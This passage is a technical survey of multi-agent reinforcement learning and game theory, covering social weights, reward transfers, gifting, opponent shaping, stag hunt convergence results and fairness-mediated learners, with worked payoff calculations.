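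Noise is closely related to credit assignment, the problem of working out which action caused a reward. As Du and colleagues point out, a single reward shared by a team can't be traced to the agent that earned it. A prosocial learner faces a milder version. If agent 1 does nothing while agent 2 collects 5 apples on its own, the algorithm makes agent 1 more likely to do nothing. Over many samples the error averages out, because agent 2 collects just as much when agent 1 is busy. *Assigning Credit with Partial Reward Decoupling in Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) reduces the problem by removing from each agent's update the terms for other agents that don't contribute to its gradient on average. For a prosocial learner, this would mean ignoring the rewards of agents it can't affect.

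Neither part of the gradient accounts for how agent 2 will learn. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) makes this point about ordinary gradient learning, which treats the other agent's parameters as fixed. Suppose agent 2 has not yet discovered the apples and never goes through the gate. Opening the gate then costs agent 1 a point and gives agent 2 nothing, so agent 1 learns to keep it shut at any social weight below 1. Agent 2 might have discovered the apples if the gate had stayed open for a while, but agent 1's gradient does not include this possibility.

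### Shaping, transfers and modelling the other learner

Designers can influence what an agent learns by changing its social weight, using potential-based shaping, letting agents transfer rewards, or having an agent predict how its partner will learn. These methods have very different effects in the single-round donation game.

Potential-based shaping leaves a single agent's best policies unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, prove that it also leaves the Nash equilibria of a Markov game unchanged, even if each agent has its own potential function Φ. They also prove that any other added reward that depends only on the states before and after a step can change the equilibria of some games. They propose potential-based shaping as a way to speed up learning. In the single-round donation game, Φ is zero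 once the game ends, so shaping adds the same constant to an agent's reward in all four outcomes, and defection stays dominant.

An other-regarding reward can add or remove equilibria in the game the agents learn from. When both agents have α above 1/3, mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium of the subjective donation game. The objective payoffs stay the same, so an agent still loses just as much objective reward when it helps a partner who gives nothing back.

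Transfers change the objective rewards themselves. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study reward exchange, in which each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

s · (its own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) · (the sum of the others' rewards).

For two agents, reward exchange gives the weighted average U with α = 1 − s. But a prosocial learner counts its partner's reward without receiving any of it, while agents in reward exchange receive part of each other's payoffs. Suppose each agent in the donation game keeps 60% of its reward and gives the rest to the other. If only agent 1 cooperates, it ends up with 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2 instead of −1, and agent 2 ends up with 0.8 instead of 2. If both cooperate, each still gets 1, so even a selfish agent 2 now does better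 by cooperating. Reward exchange requires both agents to be bound to the agreement and to value the reward equally.

Gifting lets each agent decide whether to give some of its own reward to the others. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) study a version in which an agent chooses a gift together with its ordinary action. The other agents share the gift equally, so the group return doesn't change. In a single round, an agent always gets more reward by giving nothing, and Wang and colleagues prove that no agent gives anything in a deterministic Nash equilibrium. Gifting therefore can't make cooperation an equilibrium of the single-round donation game. It can still affect which equilibrium selfish learners reach when there are several, and in the stag hunt it made them more likely to end up hunting together. The researchers suggest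 that early gifts reduce the risk of hunting alone. However, agents choose their gifts and actions at the same time, so a partner's gift adds the same amount to the reward for hunting and for foraging. Since the gift doesn't change which action earns more reward, the effect must come from how the agents learn.

In opponent shaping, an agent keeps its own objective reward but takes into account how its partner will learn. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017) introduced the original algorithm, LOLA. A LOLA agent predicts its partner's next gradient step, Δφ₂, and maximises J₁(φ₁, φ₂ + Δφ₂), its own return after that step. Its gradient therefore includes an extra term for how changing its policy would alter the partner's step and, through that step, its own return. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), LOLA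 agents learn tit-for-tat even though they care only about their own rewards. By reciprocating, each gives the other a reason to learn to cooperate. In a single round, the partner's gradient is the same whatever the agent does, so the extra term is zero and LOLA agents defect.

LOLA assumes that its partner is an ordinary gradient learner, which is false when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) shows that LOLA's updates can also push agents away from a Nash equilibrium they have already reached.

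| Method | Objective reward | What the agent maximises | Result in the single-round donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | Unchanged | Own reward plus a shaping term | Mutual defection |
| Other-regarding reward | Unchanged | Weighted average of both rewards | Mutual cooperation if both have α above 1/3 |
| Reward exchange | Redistributed by agreement | Own reward after the exchange | Mutual cooperation if both give up more than 1/3 |
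| Gifting | Redistributed when an agent gives | Own reward after gifts | Mutual defection without gifts |
| Opponent shaping | Unchanged | Own return after the partner's next learning step | Mutual defection |

### The smallest transfer that resolves a dilemma

Willis and colleagues (2023) call a dilemma resolved when the outcome with the highest group return is dominant for every agent. They look for the largest share of its own reward that each agent can keep while the dilemma is resolved. In their main example, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. An agent therefore gains 1 by defecting and gives its partner 3 by cooperating, whatever its partner does.

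Suppose each agent keeps a share s of its reward and gives the rest to the other. An agent that switches from defection to cooperation reduces its own reward by 1, so it loses s after sharing. Its partner gains 3, and the agent receives 3(1 − s) of that. Cooperation is therefore better when 3(1 − s) > s, or when s is below 3/4. If each keeps 70%, for example, an agent facing a cooperator gets 3 by cooperating and 2.8 by defecting, while an agent facing a defector gets 1.2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Both agents then cooperate, and each earns 3 instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. In the donation game, where the benefit is only 2, s must be below 2/3, which matches the threshold of α = 1/3.

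With three or more agents, equal sharing can make agents give away more of their rewards than necessary. Suppose three agents stand in a circle, and each can give 3 to the next by giving up 1. Under equal sharing, each agent must give away 40% of its reward, half of it to an agent whose choice doesn't affect it. If each agent instead transfers only to the one whose cooperation benefits it, 25% is enough. To find the best transfers in general, Willis and colleagues solve a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. The solution gives the fraction of its reward that each agent transfers to every other agent, and makes the smallest share that any agent keeps as large as possible. The constraints ensure that no agent gains by defecting, whatever the others do. The number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of agents, and in one test solving the program took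 0.02 seconds for 8 agents and 86 seconds for 17.

If each agent's cooperation instead benefits all the others equally, no arrangement improves on equal sharing. The share an agent can keep is then b/(b + c(n − 1)), where b is the total benefit to the others. With b = 3 and c = 1, this is 3/4 for two agents, 1/4 for ten and about 3% for a hundred. The same calculation applies to prosocial learners who divide their concern equally among the others, so the weight they need to put on the others' rewards approaches 1 as the group grows.

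An agent might still have reason to refuse such an agreement. In the game of chicken, which Willis and colleagues consider, an agent that expects its partner to cooperate can get 4 by defecting but only 3 under the agreement. They also leave open how to divide the rewards fairly, since their definition of a resolved dilemma concerns only the group return.

In larger environments, where researchers can't list every combination of strategies, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimates the share by training agents. The researchers first train PPO agents on their own rewards, which usually makes the agents selfish, and then lower s in steps. Their estimate is the largest s at which the group return is not significantly below the best they measured. They tested two environments with seven agents each. In Commons Harvest, apples stop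 growing back if the agents strip a patch bare, and in Clean Up, apples grow only if someone cleans a river. With five training runs at each step, the estimates were 0.29–0.33 for Commons Harvest and 0.25–0.29 for Clean Up. Counting all seven agents equally would mean an s of 1/7, or about 0.14.

In both environments, the average group return was highest when agents kept an intermediate share of their own reward rather than the smallest share. The researchers suggest that agents who keep more of their own reward have less trouble with credit assignment. The evidence for this is weak, because returns at slightly lower shares were not significantly worse. A third environment, with mushrooms that benefit different agents, gives some further support, as sharing rewards slightly lowered the group return there. A selfish agent with enough foresight would already have picked the mushrooms that benefit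 everyone, and the researchers think sharing probably made this strategy harder to learn.

In one Clean Up run, an agent that had left the river to collect apples became a full-time cleaner once the agents shared their rewards. It collected no apples, so all its reward came from its share of what the others collected. A prosocial learner could learn the same behaviour by counting the others' apples in its subjective reward, but its objective reward would be zero without a transfer.

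## When does caring about the other lead both agents to the better equilibrium?

In the stag hunt, an agent that counts its partner's reward can help bring about joint hunting and earn more objective reward than if it had learned from its own reward alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove this for a class of two-agent games and test it in larger ones.

### How a social weight lowers the threshold for hunting

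In the first stag hunt, with payoffs of 2 for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −3 for hunting alone, a selfish agent hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability above 0.8. An agent with a social weight of 0.5 learns from the average of the two payoffs, which gives it these subjective rewards:

| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts** | 2 | −1 |
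| **Agent 1 forages** | −1 | 1 |

If agent 1 expects agent 2 to hunt with probability p, hunting is now worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 and foraging is worth −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p. Hunting is better when p is above 0.4. The threshold has halved for two reasons. Hunting alone is less bad, because agent 1 puts only half the weight on its own loss. Foraging while agent 2 hunts is much worse, because it leaves agent 2 with −3.

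For the general case, let h be the payoff for hunting together, g for hunting alone, c for foraging while the partner hunts, and m for foraging together. An agent with social weight α prefers to hunt if

p·h + (1 − p)·[(1 − α)g + αc] ≥ p·[(1 − α)c + αg] + (1 − p)·m.

Solving for p gives the critical belief above which the agent hunts:

p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

With the payoffs above, p* = 0.8(1 − α). When foraging gives the same reward whatever the partner does, as it does here, an agent with α = 0.5 has a p* below one half, however large the penalty for hunting alone.

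Suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to hunt half the time. Hunting lowers agent 1's expected objective reward by 1.5 and raises agent 2's by 2.5. A selfish agent 1 would forage, which would push agent 2 toward foraging too. With α = 0.5, agent 1 hunts despite its lower expected objective reward, which gives agent 2 more reason to learn to hunt.

The effect is easy to calculate for the simple gradient learners described earlier. They end up hunting together if their probabilities of hunting start with a sum greater than the sum of the two agents' critical beliefs. With starting points spread evenly, the results are:

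| Pair | Sum needed | Starting points that lead to joint hunting | Each agent's average objective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both selfish | 1.6 | 8% | 1.08 |
| One with α = 0.5 | 1.2 | 32% | 1.32 |
| Both with α = 0.5 | 0.8 | 68% | 1.68 |

An agent paired with a selfish learner raises its average objective reward from 1.08 to 1.32 by learning from something other than that reward. These figures cover only what the agents earn after learning ends. Agent 1 earns 4 less per round by hunting alone than by foraging, and 1 more by hunting jointly, so it needs four rounds of joint hunting to make up for each round alone.

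Game theorists also compare the two equilibria by multiplying what each agent would lose if it alone abandoned the equilibrium. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, and Wang and colleagues note that it has the larger basin of attraction. For two selfish agents, the product is 1 × 1 = 1 for joint hunting and 4 × 4 = 16 for joint foraging. If both agents have α = 0.5, the products of their subjective losses are 9 for joint hunting and 4 for joint foraging, so joint hunting becomes risk-dominant. If only one agent has α = 0.5, the products are 3 and 8, so joint foraging remains risk-dominant by a smaller margin. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) cites results showing that agents using another family of learning rules may also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium of a stag hunt, although both would prefer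 the other one.

### The theorem and its guarantee

Peysakhovich and Lerer define a generalised stag hunt as a symmetric two-action game with payoffs h > c ≥ m > g. Joint hunting gives each agent the highest payoff (h), hunting alone gives the lowest (g), and a forager does at least as well when its partner hunts (c) as when its partner forages (m). They prove in Theorem 1 that the basin of attraction of joint hunting grows as either agent's social weight α increases. They also prove that there is a threshold ᾱ, with 0 < ᾱ ≤ 1, such that if either agent's α is at least ᾱ, joint hunting is the only equilibrium that attracts learners from interior starting points, where neither agent is yet certain to hunt or to forage.

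The first step of the proof is to show that social weights do not create new equilibria. Joint hunting remains an equilibrium at every α because it gives both agents the most they can get. An outcome in which only one agent hunts is never an equilibrium, since the forager would always prefer to hunt. Joint foraging may stop being an equilibrium. Learning can therefore end only at joint hunting or joint foraging, and p* determines the boundary between their basins. Because c is greater than g, p* falls as α rises. Once p* reaches 0 for one agent, that agent hunts whatever it expects its partner to do, and even a selfish partner then does best by hunting too.

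Setting p* to 0 gives the weight needed for certainty:

ᾱ = (m − g)/(c − g).

In the first stag hunt, c and m are both 1, so ᾱ is 1. If agent 2 forages, it gets 1 whether or not agent 1 hunts, so hunting alone lowers agent 1's reward without raising agent 2's. Any agent that gives its own reward some weight will therefore forage when it is sure that its partner will. A social weight of 0.5 or 0.9 enlarges the basin of joint hunting but does not guarantee it. Even an agent with α = 1 is indifferent if its partner is certain to forage, so the guarantee covers only interior starting points.

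A smaller weight is enough if hunting alone helps the partner. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) uses a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| | Agent 2 hunts | Agent 2 forages |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hunts** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Agent 1 forages** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here an agent that hunts alone loses 1 compared with joint foraging, but its partner gains 1. A selfish agent has a p* of 0.5, an agent with α = 0.25 has a p* of 0.25, and ᾱ is 0.5. With α = 0.6, agent 1 gets a subjective reward of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2 from hunting alone and 2 from joint foraging, so it hunts whatever agent 2 does. A selfish agent 2 then gets 4 by hunting and 3 by foraging, so it learns to hunt, and both agents get an objective reward of 4.

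In a corollary, Peysakhovich and Lerer extend the result to symmetric games with more than two actions, provided that the agents choose the same action in every deterministic equilibrium and that any two actions, taken on their own, form a generalised stag hunt. If either agent in such a game has a large enough social weight, the pair can converge only to the equilibrium with the highest reward for both. The proof ranks the actions by the reward the agents get when both choose the same one. A sufficiently prosocial agent prefers the higher-ranked of any two actions, and once it has settled on the best one, its partner does best by matching it.

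### Experiments with two agents

Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of policy gradient agents on matrix stag hunts that kept the payoffs of 2 and 1 but varied the penalty for hunting alone. Each agent had a social weight α of either 0 or 0.5. They trained the agents for 400 rounds, averaged behaviour over the last 50, and repeated this with 300 pairs. Joint hunting became more likely when both agents had the positive weight, and almost as likely when only one did, though neither setup guaranteed it. They also trained 100 pairs for 2,000 rounds with agents that acted at random 5% of the time, and a single prosocial agent again made joint hunting more likely.

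For simple gradient learners, the calculated effect of the second prosocial agent is much larger than this. The size of the improvement depends on the learning rule and the payoffs, as Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge, so the theorem predicts the direction of the improvement more reliably than its size.

Most pairs of selfish agents failed to learn to hunt together in experiments by Wang and colleagues. They trained 1,024 pairs with deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the value of each action. With the same payoffs of 2 and 1, 25.4% of pairs learned to hunt together when hunting alone paid −2, 8.6% when it paid −6, and none when it paid −10. The critical beliefs for a selfish agent in these three cases are 0.75, 0.875 and about 0.92. A social weight of 0.5 would halve each of them.

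Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested four games in which hunting and foraging are strategies that agents have to discover, rather than single actions. Three are played on a 5 × 5 grid, and the fourth is adapted from the Atari game Pong.

| Game | Safe strategy | Coordinated strategy | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov Stag Hunt | Collect plants worth 1 and avoid the stag | Step on the stag together for 5 each | Stepping on it alone brings a penalty |
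| Harvest | Pick young plants for 1 | Wait for plants to mature, when picking one gives both agents 2 | The partner picks them young |
| Escalation | Stop early | Step together onto a series of marked squares for 1 each per step | If the partner stops first, the penalty grows with the length of the streak |
| Escalation Pong | Drop the ball early | Keep the rally going for 1 each per hit | If the partner drops the ball, the penalty grows with the number of hits |

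The agents in the grid games learned from images of the board, using a neural network and a policy gradient algorithm. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained them for 200,000 episodes in Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest and for 500,000 in Escalation. The Pong agents learned from the screen's pixels over 380,000 games. In every game, both agents started with random policies and learned by playing each other. The researchers scored every pair by the objective reward that went to the agent they controlled.

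Across the four games, greater risk reduced coordination, and social preferences generally helped. In both versions of Escalation, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and with the number of prosocial agents, because a pair can gradually learn to coordinate for longer. The effects were weakest in Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest at extremely high risk.

Making only one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute this to what agents experience while still acting at random. In Harvest, they often pick mature plants by accident, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag moves toward the nearest agent, which tends to step on it while its partner is elsewhere. Even a prosocial agent then learns to avoid the stag, since it suffers the penalty and its partner gains nothing. If both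 agents are prosocial, each also has a reason to keep its partner from being hurt. When the researchers made the stag run away instead, the agents never learned to hunt, because they rarely stepped on it at the same moment and so had little chance to learn the value of doing so, with or without a social weight.

### Groups of five

With more agents, the effect of a single prosocial agent depends on who interacts with whom. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on a network, where each chose one action per round and played the matrix stag hunt with all its neighbours. In a star network, four agents are connected only to a central one. Making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. In a fully connected network, where every agent plays with every other, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

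This follows from the payoffs of the first stag hunt. In the star, each outer agent plays only with the centre, so if the centre reliably hunts, every outer agent earns 2 by hunting and 1 by foraging. In the fully connected network, each agent has four neighbours, and a selfish agent needs them to hunt 80% of the time on average. If one reliably hunts, the other three still have to hunt about 73% of the time. Selfish agents also coordinate on hunting less often in larger groups. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, with a payoff of −6 for hunting alone, all agents learned to hunt in 8.6% of runs for pairs, 7.8% for fully connected groups of three and 5.1% for groups of four.

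Coordination is harder still in the weak-link game, where each of five agents chooses an effort between 0 and 5 and receives A times the lowest effort in the group minus its own effort. The agents are in equilibrium whenever they all choose the same effort, and an effort of 5 is best for everyone. For this game, Peysakhovich and Lerer defined a prosocial agent's reward as a combination of its own reward and the group's average, and they trained 100 groups for each setting. Coordination on the best equilibrium remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial and A was high.

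Raising its effort from 4 to 5 takes 1 off an agent's reward and brings a benefit only if all four of the others choose 5. If P is the probability that they do, a selfish agent gains on average when A·P is above 1. For an agent that weighs its own reward and the group's average equally, A·P only has to be above 0.6, because the extra effort barely lowers the average. But if the others choose their efforts at random, P is 1 in 1,296, so even the prosocial agent would need an A of almost 800. Caring about the group makes the agent more willing to raise its effort, but it doesn't make the four others choose the same effort at once.

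### Noise and other routes to joint hunting

Agents that have learned to hunt together may not continue. *The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) points out that each agent still tries other actions while it learns, and its partner cannot tell this exploration from a lasting change of strategy. If the partner's hunting seems to fall below p*, a selfish agent starts to forage, and the pair slides back to joint foraging. In the first stag hunt, a selfish agent hunts as long as its partner forages no more than 20% of the time, while an agent with α = 0.5 tolerates up to 60%. This tolerance can lower the agent's objective reward. Against a partner that forages half the time, hunting gives an average of −0.5, while foraging would give 1.

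Ganguly and colleagues argue that agents do not need prosocial rewards to keep cooperating. Their agents estimate how often the partner hunts, written p̂, and multiply the size of each learning update by 1/(1 + β·p̂(1 − p̂)), where β controls how cautious they are. With β = 4, an agent halves its updates when its partner hunts half the time, but cuts them by only about a sixth when the partner hunts 95% of the time. In their stag hunt experiments, cooperation among these agents stayed near 100% under severe noise, but collapsed among both selfish and prosocial agents trained in the usual way. However, the method mainly helps agents keep cooperating, whereas the theorem concerns how they reach cooperation. The method also failed when partners changed their behaviour too drastically.

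Attitudes to risk can also decide the outcome. In a multi-step stag hunt, *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) reports group returns of about 60 for the least risk-averse agents, which learned to hunt together, and about 20 for the most risk-averse, which foraged. Sometimes the choice of algorithm is enough. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) uses a stag hunt in which joint hunting yields 5, joint foraging yields 2, and a lone hunter gets 0 while the forager gets 3. Three of the algorithms tested reached joint hunting in all 30 runs, while the others reached it less consistently.

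A designer who wants joint hunting therefore has alternatives to a social weight. Wang and colleagues object to social weights because someone has to impose them on the agents. This is an obstacle if both agents must be prosocial, but a designer who controls one agent can change its reward without anyone else's consent. That agent needs to know its partner's rewards, which Ganguly and colleagues' method does not require.

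### When the agents disagree about which equilibrium is better

The theorem relies on both agents preferring the same equilibrium. In a generalised stag hunt, whatever draws the partner toward joint hunting also draws it toward the outcome that is best for the first agent. This is not true of Bach or Stravinsky, another game with two equilibria that Wang and colleagues study:

| | Agent 2 chooses Bach | Agent 2 chooses Stravinsky |
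|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both agents want to go to the same concert, but agent 1 prefers Bach and agent 2 prefers Stravinsky. A selfish agent 1 chooses Bach if it expects agent 2 to choose Bach with probability above 1/3. With α = 0.5, either concert is worth 1.5 to agent 1 if they go together, so the threshold rises to 1/2. If agent 2 is selfish and both learn by the simple gradient rule used above, the share of starting points that lead to Bach falls from 50% to about 35%. Agent 1's average objective reward drops from 1.5 to 1.35 and agent 2's rises from 1.5 to 1.65, so the group return stays at 3.

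The argument also fails in social dilemmas, because a selfish partner may prefer to exploit a cooperator, and a prosocial agent can then end up in an equilibrium that is worse for it. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that even in a stag hunt, the agent should behave selfishly if its partner does not adapt enough to learn to hunt.

They also advise against large social weights and mostly consider α up to 0.5. At or below that limit, an agent will give up some of its own expected reward only if its partner gains more than the agent loses, so the sacrifice raises the group return. With α = 0.8, it would give up 1 unit of reward to give its partner as little as 0.25. In an environment that only partly resembles a stag hunt, such an agent could learn behaviour that is bad for itself and for the pair.

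This limit conflicts with the theorem's guarantee in the first stag hunt, where the guarantee requires a weight of 1. In the second, a weight of 0.5 is just enough. The limit also protects only the group return. In the donation game, an agent with α = 0.5 still gives up 1 so that a defector gains 2.

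## When does the other agent's response repay the cost of caring?

In the stag hunt, an agent can gain by caring about its partner because both prefer the same equilibrium. In a single round of the donation game, it can't gain, because a selfish partner defects whatever the agent does. In games between these two cases, the agents' interests conflict but each still responds to the other. Caring then raises an agent's own objective reward if it changes what the partner finds worth doing and the agent gains more from that change than it loses by helping.

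### A game in which partners return effort

Bester and Güth (1994), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, compare how well agents with different preferences do when they interact rationally. In their game, each of two agents chooses a number x, which we can think of as effort. Agent i's objective reward is

x_i · (k + m·x_j − x_i).

Here k is the basic return on effort, m is how much the partner's effort adds to that return, and the final −x_i makes each further unit of effort less rewarding. Let k = 1 and m = 0.5, so each agent benefits when the other works harder.

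A selfish agent 1 earns most by choosing x₁ = (1 + 0.5x₂)/2 = 0.5 + x₂/4, so it adds a quarter unit of effort for every unit its partner adds. Two selfish agents settle at an effort of 2/3 and earn 0.444 each. If both raised their effort to 1, each would earn 0.5, but neither would stay there, because the best response to a partner's effort of 1 is 0.75.

Now let agent 1 maximise its own reward plus a fraction θ of agent 2's. With θ = 1/3, which is a social weight α of 0.25, its best choice becomes x₁ = 0.5 + x₂/3. Against a selfish agent 2, the two choices are consistent at x₁ = 8/11 ≈ 0.727 and x₂ = 15/22 ≈ 0.682. Agent 1 works harder than a selfish agent would, and agent 2 responds by working harder too. The objective rewards, with agent 1's first, are:

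| | Agent 2 selfish | Agent 2 has θ = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 selfish** | 0.444, 0.444 | 0.465, 0.446 |
| **Agent 1 has θ = 1/3** | 0.446, 0.465 | 0.469, 0.469 |

Agent 1 gets more objective reward with θ = 1/3 than with θ = 0, whichever kind of partner it meets. With a selfish partner, the gain is very small. Agent 1's extra effort would have lowered its reward by 0.0037 if agent 2 had kept its effort at 2/3. Agent 2's response adds 0.0055 to agent 1's reward, for a net gain of 0.0018, or about 0.4%. Agent 2 gains 0.020, eleven times as much.

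A selfish agent 1 can't get the same result by promising an effort of 0.727. If agent 2 believed this and chose 0.682, agent 1 would earn more by choosing 0.670 than by keeping its promise, so agent 2 has no reason to believe it. An agent that visibly cares about its partner prefers 0.727, so agent 2 can rely on it to choose that effort. Economists call this a commitment effect. McAvoy and colleagues divide it into a direct effect, the payoff lost by choosing an action that isn't best for oneself, and an indirect effect, the payoff gained from the opponent's reaction. When the departure from selfishness is small enough, the direct loss is negligible, so a favourable reaction outweighs it.

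Learning agents can produce this effect even if neither can inspect the other's reward function. Suppose both start at an effort of 2/3 and take turns choosing the best effort given the other's current one. Agent 1, with θ = 1/3, moves first and raises its effort to 0.722, which lowers its own reward by 0.003. Agent 2 sees the higher effort and raises its own to 0.681, and agent 1 is then 0.002 better off than at the start. After a few more turns they reach the efforts calculated above. Agent 1 gains overall only if it stays with the same partner long enough. If agent 2 could neither see agent 1's preference nor react to its effort, agent 1 would only lose reward.

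### The weight that serves the agent best

To find the most profitable θ, consider what a little more effort does to agent 1's own reward. With agent 2's effort fixed, an extra unit changes it at a rate of k + m·x₂ − 2x₁. But agent 2 also responds. If agent 2 has weight θ₂, its effort rises by m(1 + θ₂)/2 for each extra unit from agent 1, and each unit of agent 2's effort is worth m·x₁ to agent 1. Agent 1's own reward is therefore highest when

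k + m·x₂ − 2x₁ + m·x₁ · m(1 + θ₂)/2 = 0.

An agent with weight θ₁ does not calculate this response. It stops raising its effort when

k + m·x₂ − 2x₁ + θ₁ · m·x₂ = 0.

The two conditions agree if θ₁·x₂ = x₁ · m(1 + θ₂)/2. When both agents have the same weight, they also choose the same effort, so this simplifies to θ = m(1 + θ)/2, and the solution is

θ = m/(2 − m).

For m = 0.5, θ is 1/3. This equals the rate at which the partner returns effort, since each agent adds a third of a unit for every extra unit from the other. If both agents have this weight, neither can raise its own objective reward by switching to a different weight. In terms of the social weight α, the formula is α = m/2.

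Caring more than this quickly lowers the agent's own reward. Against a selfish partner, who returns only a quarter of any extra effort, the best θ is about 0.26, and any θ above about 0.52 leaves the agent worse off than if it were selfish. An agent that counts both rewards equally (θ = 1, or α = 0.5) earns 0.429 against a selfish partner, who earns 0.510. Two agents with θ = 1 earn 0.5 each, the highest equal reward the game allows, but either could lower its weight to 1/3 and earn 0.52, leaving the other with 0.45. The weight that maximises an agent's own reward is lower than the weight that maximises the group return.

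### When the same reasoning favours spite

If m is negative, the formula gives a negative θ, which means that the agent does best by placing a negative value on its partner's reward. Two firms selling similar products are in this position, because each firm's output lowers the price the other can charge. With m = −0.5, the self-serving weight is −0.5/2.5 = −0.2. The objective rewards are then:

| | Agent 2 selfish | Agent 2 has θ = −0.2 |
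|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 selfish** | 0.1600, 0.1600 | 0.1558, 0.1607 |
| **Agent 1 has θ = −0.2** | 0.1607, 0.1558 | 0.1563, 0.1563 |

Again, each agent earns more with a spiteful weight, whatever its partner's preference. But two spiteful agents each earn less than two selfish ones, so the choice between selfishness and spite is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

In both versions of the game, an agent gains by committing to a higher x, because the partner's response benefits the agent. When m is positive, a higher x helps the partner, and the partner responds by raising its own x. When m is negative, a higher x hurts the partner, and the partner responds by lowering its x. An agent can commit to a higher x through concern for the partner in the first case and through spite in the second.

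Bester and Güth conclude that whether evolution favours altruism depends on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements, where more from one makes more from the other worthwhile, or strategic substitutes, where it makes less worthwhile. This matters even when agents help each other. If two people share a kitchen and one visibly cares about keeping it clean for both, the other may clean less. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* credits Bolle and Possajennikov with extending the model to spite. In *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov finds that spite is evolutionarily stable for a large range of games with quadratic payoffs like Bester and Güth's, provided agents know each other's preferences.

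### A learner that switches between two goals

The agents in these models go straight to an equilibrium. McAvoy and colleagues instead simulate agents that have to learn how to behave in a repeated game, and ask whether one of them can gain by learning from something other than its own reward. In Bester and Güth's model, an effort of 0.75 each is an equilibrium only for agents who care about each other. In McAvoy and colleagues' repeated games, the outcomes that caring learners reached were also possible equilibria between selfish players, but caring made the learners more likely to reach those outcomes.

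Each agent has a memory-one strategy, which depends only on what happened in the previous round. It consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round, and one for each of the four combinations of the agent's own last move and its partner's. After each round there is a 99.9% chance of another, so the first round hardly matters. The researchers can calculate each agent's average reward exactly from the two strategies, without simulating the rounds.

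Agents learn by the local search described earlier, making small random changes that shift each probability in their strategy by at most 0.1. An agent keeps a change if the new strategy does better against its partner's current strategy by the agent's own standard, which for a selfish learner is its own average reward. Learning stops when neither agent has accepted a change for 10,000 steps.

The alternative is fairness-mediated team learning (FMTL). An FMTL learner has two goals, and at each step it pursues one of them:

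- to raise the total reward, π₁ + π₂
- to shrink the gap between the two rewards, |π₁ − π₂|.

It chooses the first goal with probability

ω = exp(−(π₁ − π₂)² / 2σ²),

and the second otherwise. The parameter σ is its tolerance for inequality, which is 0.1 in the donation game. If the two rewards are equal, ω is 1 and the learner always tries to raise the total. With a gap of 0.1 it does so 61% of the time, and with a gap of 0.3 only about 1% of the time. The first goal is equivalent to a social weight of 0.5. Neither goal gives the learner's own reward any priority over its partner's, yet the researchers judge the learner by its own reward.

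In the donation game, only about 6% of selfish pairs learned to cooperate, so a selfish learner earned about 0.06 per round on average. When one of the two used FMTL, more than 99% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and both learners earned close to 1. FMTL also worked when the benefit was only slightly larger than the cost, where cooperation is usually hard to establish.

### How one learner leads a pair out of defection

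McAvoy and colleagues started both agents with unconditional defection. Two selfish learners never escape this state, since neither can gain by cooperating with a partner who always defects. If one agent uses FMTL, the pair almost always moves to mutual cooperation.

1. Both agents earn 0. There is no gap, so the FMTL learner tries to raise the total. It accepts a strategy that sometimes cooperates, because each act of cooperation costs it 1 and gives its partner 2.
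2. The selfish partner goes on defecting and collects the benefits. The FMTL learner's own reward is now below 0.
3. As the gap widens, the FMTL learner switches to its second goal and accepts changes that make its partner's defection less profitable. When the gap has narrowed, it tries to raise the total again.
4. After several such changes, its strategy happens to reward cooperation enough that the selfish partner earns more by cooperating sometimes.
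5. Both rewards rise, and the process continues until both agents cooperate all the time.

We can calculate how much reward is enough in step 4 if the FMTL learner responds only to its partner's last move. Suppose it cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperates and q after its partner defects. By cooperating once, the partner loses 1 and raises its chance of receiving 2 in the next round by p − q. The partner therefore gains overall if 2(p − q) is greater than 1, so p − q must be greater than 1/2. If p is 0.7 and q is 0.1, the partner gains 0.2 each time it cooperates instead of defecting.

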